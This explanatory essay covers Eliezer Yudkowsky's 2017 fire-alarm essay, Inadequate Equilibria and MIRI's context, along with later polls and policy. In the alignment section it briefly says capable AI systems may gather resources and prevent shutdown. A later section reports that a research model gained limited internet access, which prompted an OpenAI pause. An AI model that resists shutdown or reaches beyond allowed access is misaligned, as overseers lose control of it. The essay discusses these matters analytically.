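# Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essays on warning signs, institutional failure and security mindset

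## Yudkowsky, MIRI and the debate about AI in autumn 2017

In October and November 2017 the American writer and decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published three essays and a short book through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small research nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* is about warning signs. *Inadequate Equilibria* is about how institutions get stuck and when an outsider can tell. The other two essays are dialogues on "security mindset", a term from computer security, and discuss what it takes to build a system that stays safe. All four texts were part of a dispute that year over whether anyone should already be working on the safety of machines that did not yet exist, although only the first has AI in its title and MIRI conceded in *Announcing “Inadequate Equilibria”* that the book "isn't about AI".

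### The author and the institute

Yudkowsky is self-taught and has no university degree. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Its stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the founders at first meant to build such a machine themselves. Yudkowsky later came to think that making it safe was the hard part. Many readers knew him for *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a long collection of essays on reasoning, and for a popular piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. By 2017 the institute had become MIRI, with Yudkowsky as a senior research fellow and Nate Soares as the executive director who set its strategy.

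MIRI's mission by then was to ensure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact on the world, and most of its public research was mathematics. Under the heading of "agent foundations" its staff studied reasoning and choice in the abstract. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) divides the work into four problems:

- Decision theory, in this setting, deals with how an agent should choose when it is itself part of the world it acts on.
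- Work on embedded world-models deals with how such an agent can represent a world that is larger than itself and contains it.
- Robust delegation is the problem of handing a task to another agent, perhaps a cleverer one, and being right to trust it.
- Subsystem alignment, new that year, is the problem of keeping the parts of a system from pursuing goals of their own.

In 2017 MIRI also began hiring software engineers for a new line of research that relied on experiments in code, and it kept many of the results private. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) gave two reasons for the secrecy. Publishing results might bring advanced AI slightly nearer and so leave less time for safety research, and researchers could think more freely if they did not have to weigh that danger with every result. The policy can't have made MIRI easier for outsiders to evaluate, and its largest funder had already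 found that difficult.

That funder was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In October 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, which MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) describes as by far the largest contribution the institute had received. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support* (2017) explains that a respected machine learning researcher had praised MIRI's work on "logical induction", a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. On balance, its advisers' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical of the research as a whole. It made the grant because it saw a "nontrivial chance" that the work would turn out to be extremely valuable, partly because nobody else was doing anything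 like it.

The cryptocurrency boom brought in a good deal more. MIRI raised about $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its total for 2016. Some 42% of that came in cryptocurrency, including $764,970 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum. It spent just under $2.1 million. In its fundraising appeal that December, MIRI planned to hire around ten researchers over two years and reckoned that this would roughly double its research staff, which puts the number at the time of the essays at about ten. (The institute has since changed course. In 2024 MIRI shifted its weight from technical research to policy and public outreach.)

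### AGI and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can do. "Narrow" AI can do only a specific task, such as playing chess or labeling photographs. People draw the line between the two in different places, which accounts for some of the disagreement about when AGI will arrive.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its builders or humanity intend. In 2016 MIRI described its goal as helping researchers to design systems "that can be aligned with our interests". Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued for years that this is much harder than giving clear instructions. Anyone who states a goal leaves out most of what they care about, and a system that searches hard for ways to achieve the stated goal is liable to find ways that harm the rest. Greater intelligence does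 not solve the problem, because a system can understand what people want without pursuing it. Almost any goal also gives a capable system some reason to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off.

### What AI could do in 2017

The AI achievement on everyone's mind that autumn was AlphaGo's success at the board game Go. Go has vastly more possible positions than chess, and programs had played it badly for decades before DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, four games to one, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, three to nothing. Experts spent the following months poring over 55 games that AlphaGo had played against itself, according to an *Atlantic* article excerpted in Afflictor's *Amazing. Strange. Alien*.

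On 18 October 2017, five days after Yudkowsky's first essay came out, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. It started from only the rules of Go and learned by playing against itself, whereas the original AlphaGo had started from a database of about 100,000 human games. MIRI's *November 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero reached superhuman strength within three days on four of Google's machine learning chips. It won all 100 of its games against the 48-chip version that had beaten Lee.

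Ian Sample of the *Guardian*, whom Dufour (2017) quotes in *Google's Artificial Intelligence*, called AlphaGo Zero a milestone on the road to general-purpose AI but noted that it could work only on certain kinds of problem. Clark (2017) used the phrase "AlphaGo Zero's intelligence explosion" in a headline for *Import AI*, a weekly newsletter on AI research. The same issue reported that Facebook was trying to have software agents learn translation by describing images to one another, which so far worked only in simple environments. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had long argued about whether AI would at some point improve very suddenly, a dispute known as the "foom" debate. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side, but Hanson disagreed.

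MIRI had already concluded from the earlier AlphaGo that existing techniques ran into surprisingly few obstacles when researchers scaled them up to a task as hard as professional Go. The result worried MIRI because it thought DeepMind had made no great conceptual advance, so rivalling humans in other fields might take fewer new ideas than its staff had supposed. They moved their estimates for AGI earlier, though not by much, and on average still gave a medium-to-high probability to there being no AGI by 2035.

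Very few people were working on alignment. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity*, a donors' guide to the research of 2017, has separate sections for only six organisations. One was the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which expected to spend about £1.3 million in 2017, including on biotechnology work. Another was the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Stuart Russell had launched the year before. The center had received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy, most of the roughly $7.5 million that the grantmaker had by then given to AI risk, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Even counting the safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI, the field was tiny compared with the effort to make AI more capable.

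### Was it too early to start?

Many prominent researchers thought this was right. In 2015 Andrew Ng, who led AI research at the Chinese search company Baidu, had compared worrying about hostile AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory, published a long attack on predictions of imminent AGI just before Yudkowsky's essay appeared. Several people recommended Brooks as the better guide in MetaFilter's *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a discussion that general readers began two days after the essay. Even people trying to build AGI could sound cautious. Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality* quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, as saying at the end of 2018 that there was "still much further to go".

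Critics who called work on AGI safety premature had several different complaints. Some said that AGI was decades away and that the field had a long record of promising too much. One MetaFilter reader remarked that AI had been ten years away for longer than he had been alive. Another complaint, which would hold even if the dates were uncertain, was that nobody can make a machine safe without knowing how it will work. The same reader compared preparing for AGI to preparing for an invasion by aliens whose technology is unknown. Others objected that the work drew attention away from existing systems, which were already learning biased behaviour from biased data.

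Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, expected certain achievements to serve as warnings, like canaries in a coal mine, and saw no need for alarm until the canaries began to collapse. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a later exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum, a respondent argued that this view depends on several conditions. There must be ample time between the first canary and AGI, and more time between AGI and machines far beyond human ability. The chance of an early arrival must be so small that acting on it would resemble Pascal's wager. Safety work must also take something away from other problems, such as the effect of AI on employment. If any of these conditions fails, the respondent argued, the case for waiting gets much weaker. This seems right, and Yudkowsky took up the question of warning time in October 2017.

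On the other side, Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, held that preparation should start at once. The right time to start on a problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long the solution will take, and nobody knew how long alignment would take. So a person could agree with Brooks about the dates and still side with Russell. MIRI's own staff were close to that position, given the odds they put on 2035. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, had answered the complaint that there was nothing to work on yet. It listed problems that they could study in the machine learning systems of the day. MIRI's answer was to study questions that it expected to matter whatever form the machine took. The paper's answer is more convincing, because researchers could more readily run experiments on the problems it listed.

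By 2017 this was no longer a fringe position. In January leading AI researchers signed the Asilomar AI Principles, which include cautions about arms races and misaligned values. The principles came out of a conference in California. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reports that Soares sat on a safety panel there with representatives of DeepMind and OpenAI, and had an exchange with Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI research. In the autumn Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* about protecting against AI's "existential threat". DeepMind, OpenAI and Facebook's laboratory all named AGI as their goal. The field thus included well-funded groups trying to build AGI and eminent people who thought it pointless to discuss the consequences, and some researchers seem to have been in both camps.

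### The order of publication

Yudkowsky's four texts came out within about six weeks.

| Date in 2017 | Text |
|---|---|
| 13 October | *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* |
| 28 October | *Inadequate Equilibria*, chapter 1 |
| By 3 November | Chapter 2 |
| 4 and 7 November | Chapter 3, in two parts |
| 9, 12 and 14 November | Chapters 4, 5 and 6 |
| 16 November | Chapter 7, and the whole book in print and as an e-book |
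| 25 November | *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* |
| 26 November | *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* |

The first date comes from MIRI's page for Yudkowsky (2017), *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. By 30 October, people were discussing the book's opening chapter on MetaFilter, in *I think therefore I am .. better?* (2017). The dates for chapters 3 to 7 are their LessWrong posting dates in Universal Time, as listed on GreaterWrong (2017), a mirror of that site.

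The essay and both dialogues appeared on MIRI's blog. Yudkowsky also posted the dialogues and the book on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning that he had started in 2009. LessWrong had fallen quiet, and its new managers were testing a redesigned site that autumn, so his chapters were among the first substantial posts on it. He also posted the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, which is for people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, calls the book a "120-page meditation". Readers could read it free online or pay what they liked for a download. A supplement, Yudkowsky (2017), *Hero Licensing*, is an imaginary conversation that he had largely written in 2014.

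The texts were partly meant for insiders. In its strategy for the year, MIRI had promised to write up its view of the situation as a starting point for discussion with the leading AI companies, other safety groups and funders. In its December appeal, MIRI referred donors to the fire alarm essay for its new views and to the first dialogue for its idea of a well-understood system, so these texts also helped explain what donations were for. The book was meant for a wider audience, anyone who wonders when they can do better than the status quo, but MIRI ranked it among its most important nontechnical publications because it sets out the tools MIRI used to judge whether a project was promising. Yudkowsky invented two characters for the dialogues. MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017) introduces them as Amber, a philanthropist who wants a more reliable Internet, and Coral, a computer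 security professional.

In the October essay, Yudkowsky asked whether any event before AGI would make it clear to everyone that it was time to act. In the book, he asked when a person can reasonably expect to know or do better than the established experts. The first dialogue is about what separates people who can build secure systems from people who only worry about attacks. The second is about how much hope there is for a project that has to build something entirely new without anyone who can build secure systems.

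## Why Yudkowsky expected no agreed warning before AGI

Yudkowsky begins the October essay with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who sat students down to fill out a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those sitting with two actors told to ignore it. When the experiment was run on eight groups of three real students, someone reported the smoke in only three groups, although it eventually made people cough. If each student had been as likely to report it in company as alone, someone would have done so in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³).

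Yudkowsky explains this by pluralistic ignorance. People hide their worry, see others looking calm, and wrongly conclude that nobody is worried. A fire alarm gets them moving because it creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it is ringing, everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Someone who walks out then doesn't risk looking foolish. Yudkowsky thinks smoke from under a door is stronger evidence of a fire than an alarm, and he could not remember ever leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire. He infers that people misread their own hesitation. They think they hesitate because they doubt there is a fire, but if that were the reason, they would hesitate more at an alarm than at smoke.

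A "fire alarm" for AGI would be a signal that makes it common knowledge that it is time to act and that nobody will look foolish for acting. Yudkowsky allows that there may be plenty of evidence that AGI is approaching.

The students' own accounts fit this explanation only loosely. In *Beyond fire alarms*, Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, recounts that those who stayed put said they had decided there was no fire. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas". Almost all said they had paid little attention to the others, though people can be unaware of social pressure. An earlier experiment by the same psychologists is harder to explain by embarrassment. People who heard someone having a seizure in another room were slower to help if they believed that four others could hear it too, even though none of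 the others could see them.

Diffusion of responsibility, the hope that somebody else will step forward, explains that result better. Yudkowsky's older LessWrong post *Bystander Apathy* listed it as a main cause, but he left it out of the 2017 essay. The omission matters because diffusion of responsibility can persist even with common knowledge, as when everyone agrees that a building is on fire but still expects someone else to call for help.

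Later research makes groups look less passive. Fischer and colleagues (2011), in *The bystander-effect*, pooled experiments with more than 7,000 participants and found that people are on average less likely to help when others are present, but that this effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies. Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Would I be helped?*, watched security footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and this was more likely when more people were present. Groups often seem to cope well with a danger they can recognise. Yudkowsky's analogy therefore depends on AGI remaining an ambiguous danger, and he spends most of the essay arguing that it will.

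### Five reasons against waiting

Yudkowsky thinks people who call alignment work premature are implicitly planning to wait for some event that shows AGI is near, and he gives five reasons why this is a bad plan.

Yudkowsky borrows Stuart Russell's analogy of an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years. If astronomers spotted one, people would start thinking about it at once. Someone who had worked out that preparations could wait would have a schedule of what to do and when, and Yudkowsky had never seen one for AGI. The analogy assumes that the arrival is coming, which some critics would dispute about AGI. It works against those who accept that AGI will arrive and object only to preparing now.

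Yudkowsky's next reason is that even the people who develop a technology can misjudge how close it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran the first one. Yudkowsky argues that people say "fifty years" when they can't see how to do something, and that this feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two.

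Both stories hold up, but they are weaker evidence than they look. Wright's forecast is known from his own account, which he gave in Paris on 5 November 1908 while accepting a gold medal, according to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*. *Failures in technology forecasting?* (Aird, 2020) points out that he may have embellished the story, or may just have been venting frustration in 1901. Fermi's forecast was ten per cent, and a single forecast of ten per cent is not refuted when the event happens. The figure comes from the recollections of Leo Szilard, who had conceived of the chain reaction. Fermi first responded "Nuts!", then called it a remote possibility, and said he meant ten per cent when the physicist Isidor Rabi pressed him. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website of Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares,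 adds that Fermi then reconsidered.

Aird's more serious complaint is that people who look for failed forecasts will find a few whether experts are right 99% of the time or 1%. The anecdotes show that a confident expert can be badly wrong, so expert confidence is no guarantee. But Yudkowsky also suggests that a listener learns almost nothing from a confident "decades away". That claim depends on how often such forecasts fail, which two or three chosen cases can't establish.

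Yudkowsky's third reason is that the people who know most determine when a breakthrough comes, while everyone else judges by what they know. Three months before his reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought it was decades off, but physicists outside the project had no grounds for the same confidence. Aird replies that the bomb was a wartime military secret, whereas AI research is much more open. This weakens the comparison, though outsiders can misjudge even an open field if they don't know which of its ideas matter.

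The fourth reason is that tools improve, so work that is hard now can become easy. Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how many years back one would have to go before a graduate student with current tools could match, in a week, everything the field could do with neural networks at that time. The most common answer was five. When researchers stress how laborious their work is, they are describing how hard it is with this year's tools. Their work will always feel hard, because nobody pays experts to do what has become easy.

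Finally, Yudkowsky suspected that most talk of distant AGI was not based on any model of progress. At a conference, he heard a panel of eminent researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident nobody could achieve within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no robot would be able to put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other chose Winograd schemas, which are sentences with a pronoun that only common sense can resolve. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", the reader has to work out whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Programs were scoring 50 to 60%, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% within two years.

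That forecast was narrowly correct. Its deadline fell around the start of 2019. In February 2019 OpenAI's GPT-2 set a record of about 71%, and later that year Sakaguchi and colleagues reported 90% in *WinoGrande*. So the panellist did know something about the field, which counts a little against Yudkowsky's view that experts had no model. But the quick progress after the deadline also shows that a correct two-year forecast is little support for a claim about decades.

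His other evidence was a 2017 survey of 352 machine learning researchers. Grace and colleagues asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the median answer was 44 years. They asked others when all occupations would be fully automatable, and the median answer was 121 years. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people were saying what sounded respectable. A commenter attributed it instead to the earlier questions in the survey. The second group had first estimated dates for four particular occupations and then for one they expected to be automated especially late, so to be consistent they had to give an even later date for all occupations.

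Whichever explanation is right, the respondents cannot have had a settled view. Grace and colleagues repeated the questions with 2,778 researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median dates had moved earlier, to 2047 for every task and 2116 for all occupations, which were 24 and 93 years away. The gap between them had shrunk only from 77 years to 69. The date for every task had moved thirteen years earlier since the previous survey, in 2022. Researchers were evidently responding to new evidence, but their answers were still inconsistent.

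### Why the smoke stays arguable

Yudkowsky had another reason to think no single achievement would settle the matter. AI's first impressive successes would tend to come on the tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but mainly that a machine could play chess at that level without general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was better evidence of generality, but he conceded that people could still say the same of Go.

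He also collected the conditions under which leading sceptics said they would believe AGI was near. They would have to see how to build it with their current tools, find that their work no longer felt difficult, or be struck by how intelligent a system seemed in conversation. Yudkowsky thought all of these would happen only when AGI already existed. He seems to have been wrong about conversation. Many people have found chatbots intelligent to talk to since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but no consensus followed that AGI had arrived. This still supports his main argument that there would be no agreed warning, because people disagreed about a sign he expected to be conclusive.

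### The law of continued failure

Even if a fairly clear sign did appear, Yudkowsky would not expect a good response. Under what he calls the law of continued failure, a system that is failing badly now will not start acting competently after the next warning. His example is a country that uses nine-digit numbers as the passwords to people's bank accounts and credit. He argues that a country incompetent enough to set this up will not fix it after thieves obtain a hundred million of the numbers. He was evidently thinking of American Social Security numbers and the breach at the credit bureau Equifax, which had become public five weeks earlier.

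The law has an exception for systems that already do most things right and fail at only one or two steps. This makes it hard to test, since one can always say afterwards that an institution which reformed must have been nearly competent all along. It is better read as a rule of thumb about where to put the burden of proof. Someone who expects a government or a field to come to its senses after the next shock should be able to explain why the last one didn't suffice. (Yudkowsky looked for the causes of such failures in incentives, the subject of the book that followed.)

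Yudkowsky had seen a similar pattern among MIRI's donors. Those who gave one year usually gave again the next, while those who planned to give "next year" were often still planning to a year later. He advised people who meant to work on alignment later to spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best scheme they could, and to publish it even if it was bad. He also suggested that people test their motives by imagining that everyone publicly gave AGI the same odds they did and agreed on what to do about it. If they would then feel comfortable acting, their hesitation had not been about when AGI would arrive.

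### A die that gives no warning

Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's agent foundations team, illustrated the problem of timing in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay with a player who rolls a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. The chance on each roll is 1 in 20, so the expected number of rolls, E, satisfies E = 1 + (19/20)E, which gives E = 20. After a hundred failures, the expected wait is still 20 rolls. Even a perfectly rational player therefore expects twenty more rolls just before the one that ends the game, and knows in advance that this will happen.

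Garrabrant saw nothing wrong with this, and his example supports a more favorable view of the experts than Yudkowsky's. If breakthroughs arrive this way, a forecaster who says "decades" just before AGI may have reasoned well.

But research builds on earlier work, unlike rolls of a die. A better comparison may be drawing cards from a shuffled deck of twenty until the one ace appears. The expected wait starts at 10.5 cards and falls by half a card with each failure, so after ten failures it is 5.5. Measured trends in AI look more like the deck. In March 2025 the evaluation group METR reported on the length of software tasks that AI systems could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. That length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, had risen about 14 points a year since September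 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, the group reported a record of 174, above the earlier trend.

These figures count against Yudkowsky's claim that people would remain in "pretty much the same epistemic state" after each breakthrough. Someone who follows the trends in 2026 knows more about what is coming than anyone did in 2017. But nobody knows how many breakthroughs remain before AGI. No score on either scale marks AGI, and well-informed people read the same curves differently. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years. The paper is part of a dispute with researchers who regard AI as a "normal technology" and expect much slower change.

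### Objections

Sarah Constantin, who worked on applications of machine learning and thought AGI was further off than Yudkowsky did, replied to him point by point in 2017. She granted that a secret project might be far ahead of published work, but said that seeing no sign of one was at least weak evidence against it. New papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her, which she would not have expected if secret work were far ahead. She also thought that most progress came from more computing power and that systems generalised poorly from one problem to another. She believed AGI would need new theoretical ideas, and was confident that the ideas already published would not produce it in five to ten years.

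Her argument about secrecy is good. Her forecast is harder to judge, because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, had appeared four months earlier, and scale, helped by later ideas, took it much further than she expected. She was disputing the essay's tone more than its thesis, and when another reader pressed her, she said she didn't really disagree about the fire alarm.

Another commenter noted that people leave when a fire alarm rings because schools drilled them to as children. Perhaps researchers and officials could pick a somewhat arbitrary advance in AI and practise responding to it. But the same commenter recognised that if safety work should already be under way, an alarm for starting it comes too late. The idea makes more sense for stronger measures, such as halting a project. In 2023, AI companies began to write something like this into their safety policies,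 naming dangerous capabilities and promising particular precautions if a model acquired them. However, each company chooses its own thresholds, so they do not amount to a public alarm.

Grace disputes the metaphor itself, arguing that fire alarms do not reliably free people from group paralysis. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, but the participants sitting with actors did not leave. In 1979, ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester. All were in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals although they could hear the alarms. Grace thinks that when alarms do work, it is often because they wake people or because an authority insists that everyone leave. Alarms also give a nervous person something to point to besides their own judgement.

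In her alternative, one person asks whether anyone else can smell smoke, another goes to look, and concern gradually grows or fades as they compare notes. She thinks societies handle many risks this way. In the 1970s, for example, a few scientists worried about recombinant DNA, and their concern spread until the field held a conference on it, though there was no moment at which everyone agreed. She concludes that the lack of an alarm is no reason to rush into action, but that people should correct for their reluctance to look afraid. She also thinks those who want an alarm should build one by choosing measurable thresholds in advance and getting authorities to endorse them.

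One answer to Grace is that a world without alarms is not reassuring. Concern about COVID-19 also grew gradually, and in many countries too slowly. She partly concedes this, since she doubts that the usual process is up to the challenge and suspects that coordinated action on AI will come too late. Still, she is probably right about how concern spreads, and that affects what to expect without an agreed sign.

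### What has happened since

Yudkowsky's central prediction was that no unmistakable and generally accepted sign would precede AGI, and it has held so far. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that AI systems have achieved various milestones researchers had proposed as indicators, without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. It also says some people saw ChatGPT as a partial alarm, because public awareness and work on safety both grew after its release.

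The essay has fared worse on whether people would act or speak up without such a sign. Yudkowsky expected prestigious heads of AI laboratories to go on mocking the fear of extinction until the end. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, but no leading laboratory stopped. That May, however, it became hard to suppose that only cranks were worried, because the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

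He had also predicted that any general panic would focus on fairly trivial dangers. In a Quinnipiac poll of September 2026, cited in Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026), 73% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) found that 64% hold this view, including majorities of both parties. Published polls also counter pluralistic ignorance, because worried people can see how many others are worried. But they don't show agreement about when AGI will come or what to do, and expressing concern to a pollster requires no sacrifice.

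In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar responded to some of this concern by introducing a bill that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. *Reason* reported on the bill that November in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*. The bill has not become law. If Congress keeps debating such bills without passing any, the law of continued failure will look more plausible.

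The clearest case of action came from a laboratory, OpenAI, which announced a two-week pause of some of its training in August 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes another pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. When it resumed, it cut frontier training off from the live internet. OpenAI did not need to agree with anyone about when AGI would arrive in order to do this.

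## When an outsider can know better than institutions: Inadequate Equilibria

In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky retells an old joke in which two economists pass a $20 bill on the street. One points it out, and the other says it can't be real, because someone would have picked it up already. Yudkowsky thinks the sceptical economist is wrong if the street is quiet. Five of the twenty young people he asked had found a $20 bill at some point. But a bill that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station in New York is probably fake or glued down, because thousands of people have had the chance to take it.

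Anyone who thinks they have caught an institution in a mistake should ask whether the people able to correct it would gain by doing so. In the stock market, firms pay physicists large sums to find mispriced shares, and whoever trades on an error also helps to correct it, so Yudkowsky doesn't expect to beat them. But only a central bank's board can change the bank's policy, and board members earn no bonus for getting it right.

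### Efficient, inexploitable and adequate

The second chapter defines three terms. A price is efficient relative to a person if that person can't predict its average change, though the price can still move sharply. For example, a share with a 30% chance of rising $10 and a 20% chance of falling $15 has an expected change of zero.

A system is inexploitable in some resource, such as money, if a person can't find a strategy that knowably gets them much more of it than others get. Only strategies the person is competent to think of and carry out count.

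Adequacy concerns the rate at which a system turns one thing into another, such as dollars into lives saved. A system is inadequate at a given rate if its members could achieve that rate together, and many of them would like to, but they achieve a lower one. A system can therefore be adequate at one rate and inadequate at another. For example, a health system might have taken every chance to save 10,000 lives for $100,000, and so be adequate at that rate, but still be missing many chances to save 10,000 lives for $10 million.

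Yudkowsky illustrates the difference between the first two ideas with an imaginary town called Boomville, where 10,000 houses are for sale and 20,000 people believe that prices can only rise. They bid until half of them give up. Fund managers can see that prices will fall, but they can't short-sell a house, which would mean borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later for less. The price is inefficient because informed people can predict its fall, but the market is inexploitable because they can't profit from the prediction. If a house were underpriced, though, any of them could profit by buying it, so buyers in Boomville should expect many bad deals and few bargains.

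Suppose builders in Boomville could house everyone at half the cost, but a zoning rule forbids it. The town is then inadequate at turning dollars into homes, but nobody can get rich from knowing this.

People often assume that if a system does its job badly, they could do better and take over. Yudkowsky calls this the Free Energy Fallacy. The members of a bad system are usually competing hard for something else, so they have left no easy rewards. In his simplified model of academia, researchers want citations and funders want prestige. Research that would save many lives but bring neither goes undone, because an altruistic researcher can't find a funder and an altruistic funder can't find a qualified researcher. If only one side had the wrong incentives, a single altruist on that side could fix the problem. Yudkowsky therefore expects large, lasting failures to involve either two broken parts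 or one decision-maker whom nobody else can overrule.

### Three causes of inadequacy

The third chapter sorts the causes into three groups, which together explain why Yudkowsky expects failing systems to go on failing after a warning.

Decision-makers sometimes don't benefit from deciding well. In *Book Review* (2017), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander illustrates this with invented scores for central bankers. Bankers who keep money tight get 10 points if the economy booms and 0 if it collapses, since they did the respectable thing. Bankers who loosen it get 10 for a boom but −10 for a collapse. If the chance of a boom is p with tight money and q with loose money, the expected scores are 10p and 20q − 10, so a banker gains by loosening only if q is greater than (1 + p)/2. If tight money gives a 20% chance of a boom, for example, loose money has to give more than 60%. A banker could therefore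 know that loosening would more than double the chance of a boom and still prefer not to do it.

Asymmetric information means that someone has the knowledge a decision requires but can't convey it credibly. The seller of a sound used car can't prove it by saying so, because the seller of a bad one, a "lemon", would say the same. Buyers might then offer only $8,000 for a car worth $10,000, so owners of sound cars withdraw from the market and the average car for sale gets worse. Yudkowsky thinks appeals for public attention have the same problem, because someone who has found a deadly mistake that is easy to fix sounds just like everyone else who is indignant about something.

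The cause he stresses most is a bad Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. Yudkowsky imagines a site called Danslist that is better than Craigslist, the classified-ads site. With made-up payoffs, the seller's first, the choice looks like this:

| | Buyer uses Craigslist | Buyer uses Danslist |
|---|---|---|
| Seller uses Craigslist | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
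| Seller uses Danslist | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The buyer and seller would both prefer to meet on Danslist, but neither gains by going there alone. A seller who thinks the buyer will switch with probability p expects a payoff of 2p from switching and 1 − p from staying, so they switch only if p is above one third. In *Scott Alexander on Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Kling quotes a more familiar example from Alexander's review. People who hate Facebook stay because their friends are there, and they lack common knowledge that everyone would leave at once.

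### Feeding babies through a vein

Yudkowsky's main example is the formula that hospitals feed intravenously to babies whose digestive systems don't work. From 1961 the formula used soybean oil as its fat. Its designers had matched the total fat in breast milk without distinguishing between kinds of fat. Soybean oil is high in omega-6 fats, which interfere with the body's production of DHA, an omega-3 fat that babies need. Many of the babies developed liver disease. In a study Yudkowsky quotes of babies whose livers were already damaged, 18 of the 49 who received soybean oil died or needed a liver transplant (37%), compared with 4 of the 42 who received fish oil (9%).

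Yudkowsky cites about a thousand American babies born each year with short bowel syndrome, the main condition involved, of whom a few hundred, by his count, die or suffer brain damage. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes of "thousands" in his review, which is inconsistent with Yudkowsky's figures.

The fish-oil product, Omegaven, was sold in Europe, but for years Boston Children's Hospital was the only American hospital that could provide it. Some parents drove for hours every month to collect it. By 2016, doctors elsewhere could apply for emergency permission to use it on a baby whose liver was already damaged.

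Yudkowsky finds that all three causes contributed. Running a large, conclusive trial would have brought researchers little credit, since journals and hiring committees reward discoveries more than confirmations, and a doctor who used an unapproved formula risked losing their job. The few people who understood the fats couldn't get others to listen. Each institution was also responding sensibly to the others. For example, a hospital that published its death rates when no others did would only frighten patients away. One of his characters concludes that altruists shouldn't rush to fund a large study, because it wouldn't be enough to fix the problem.

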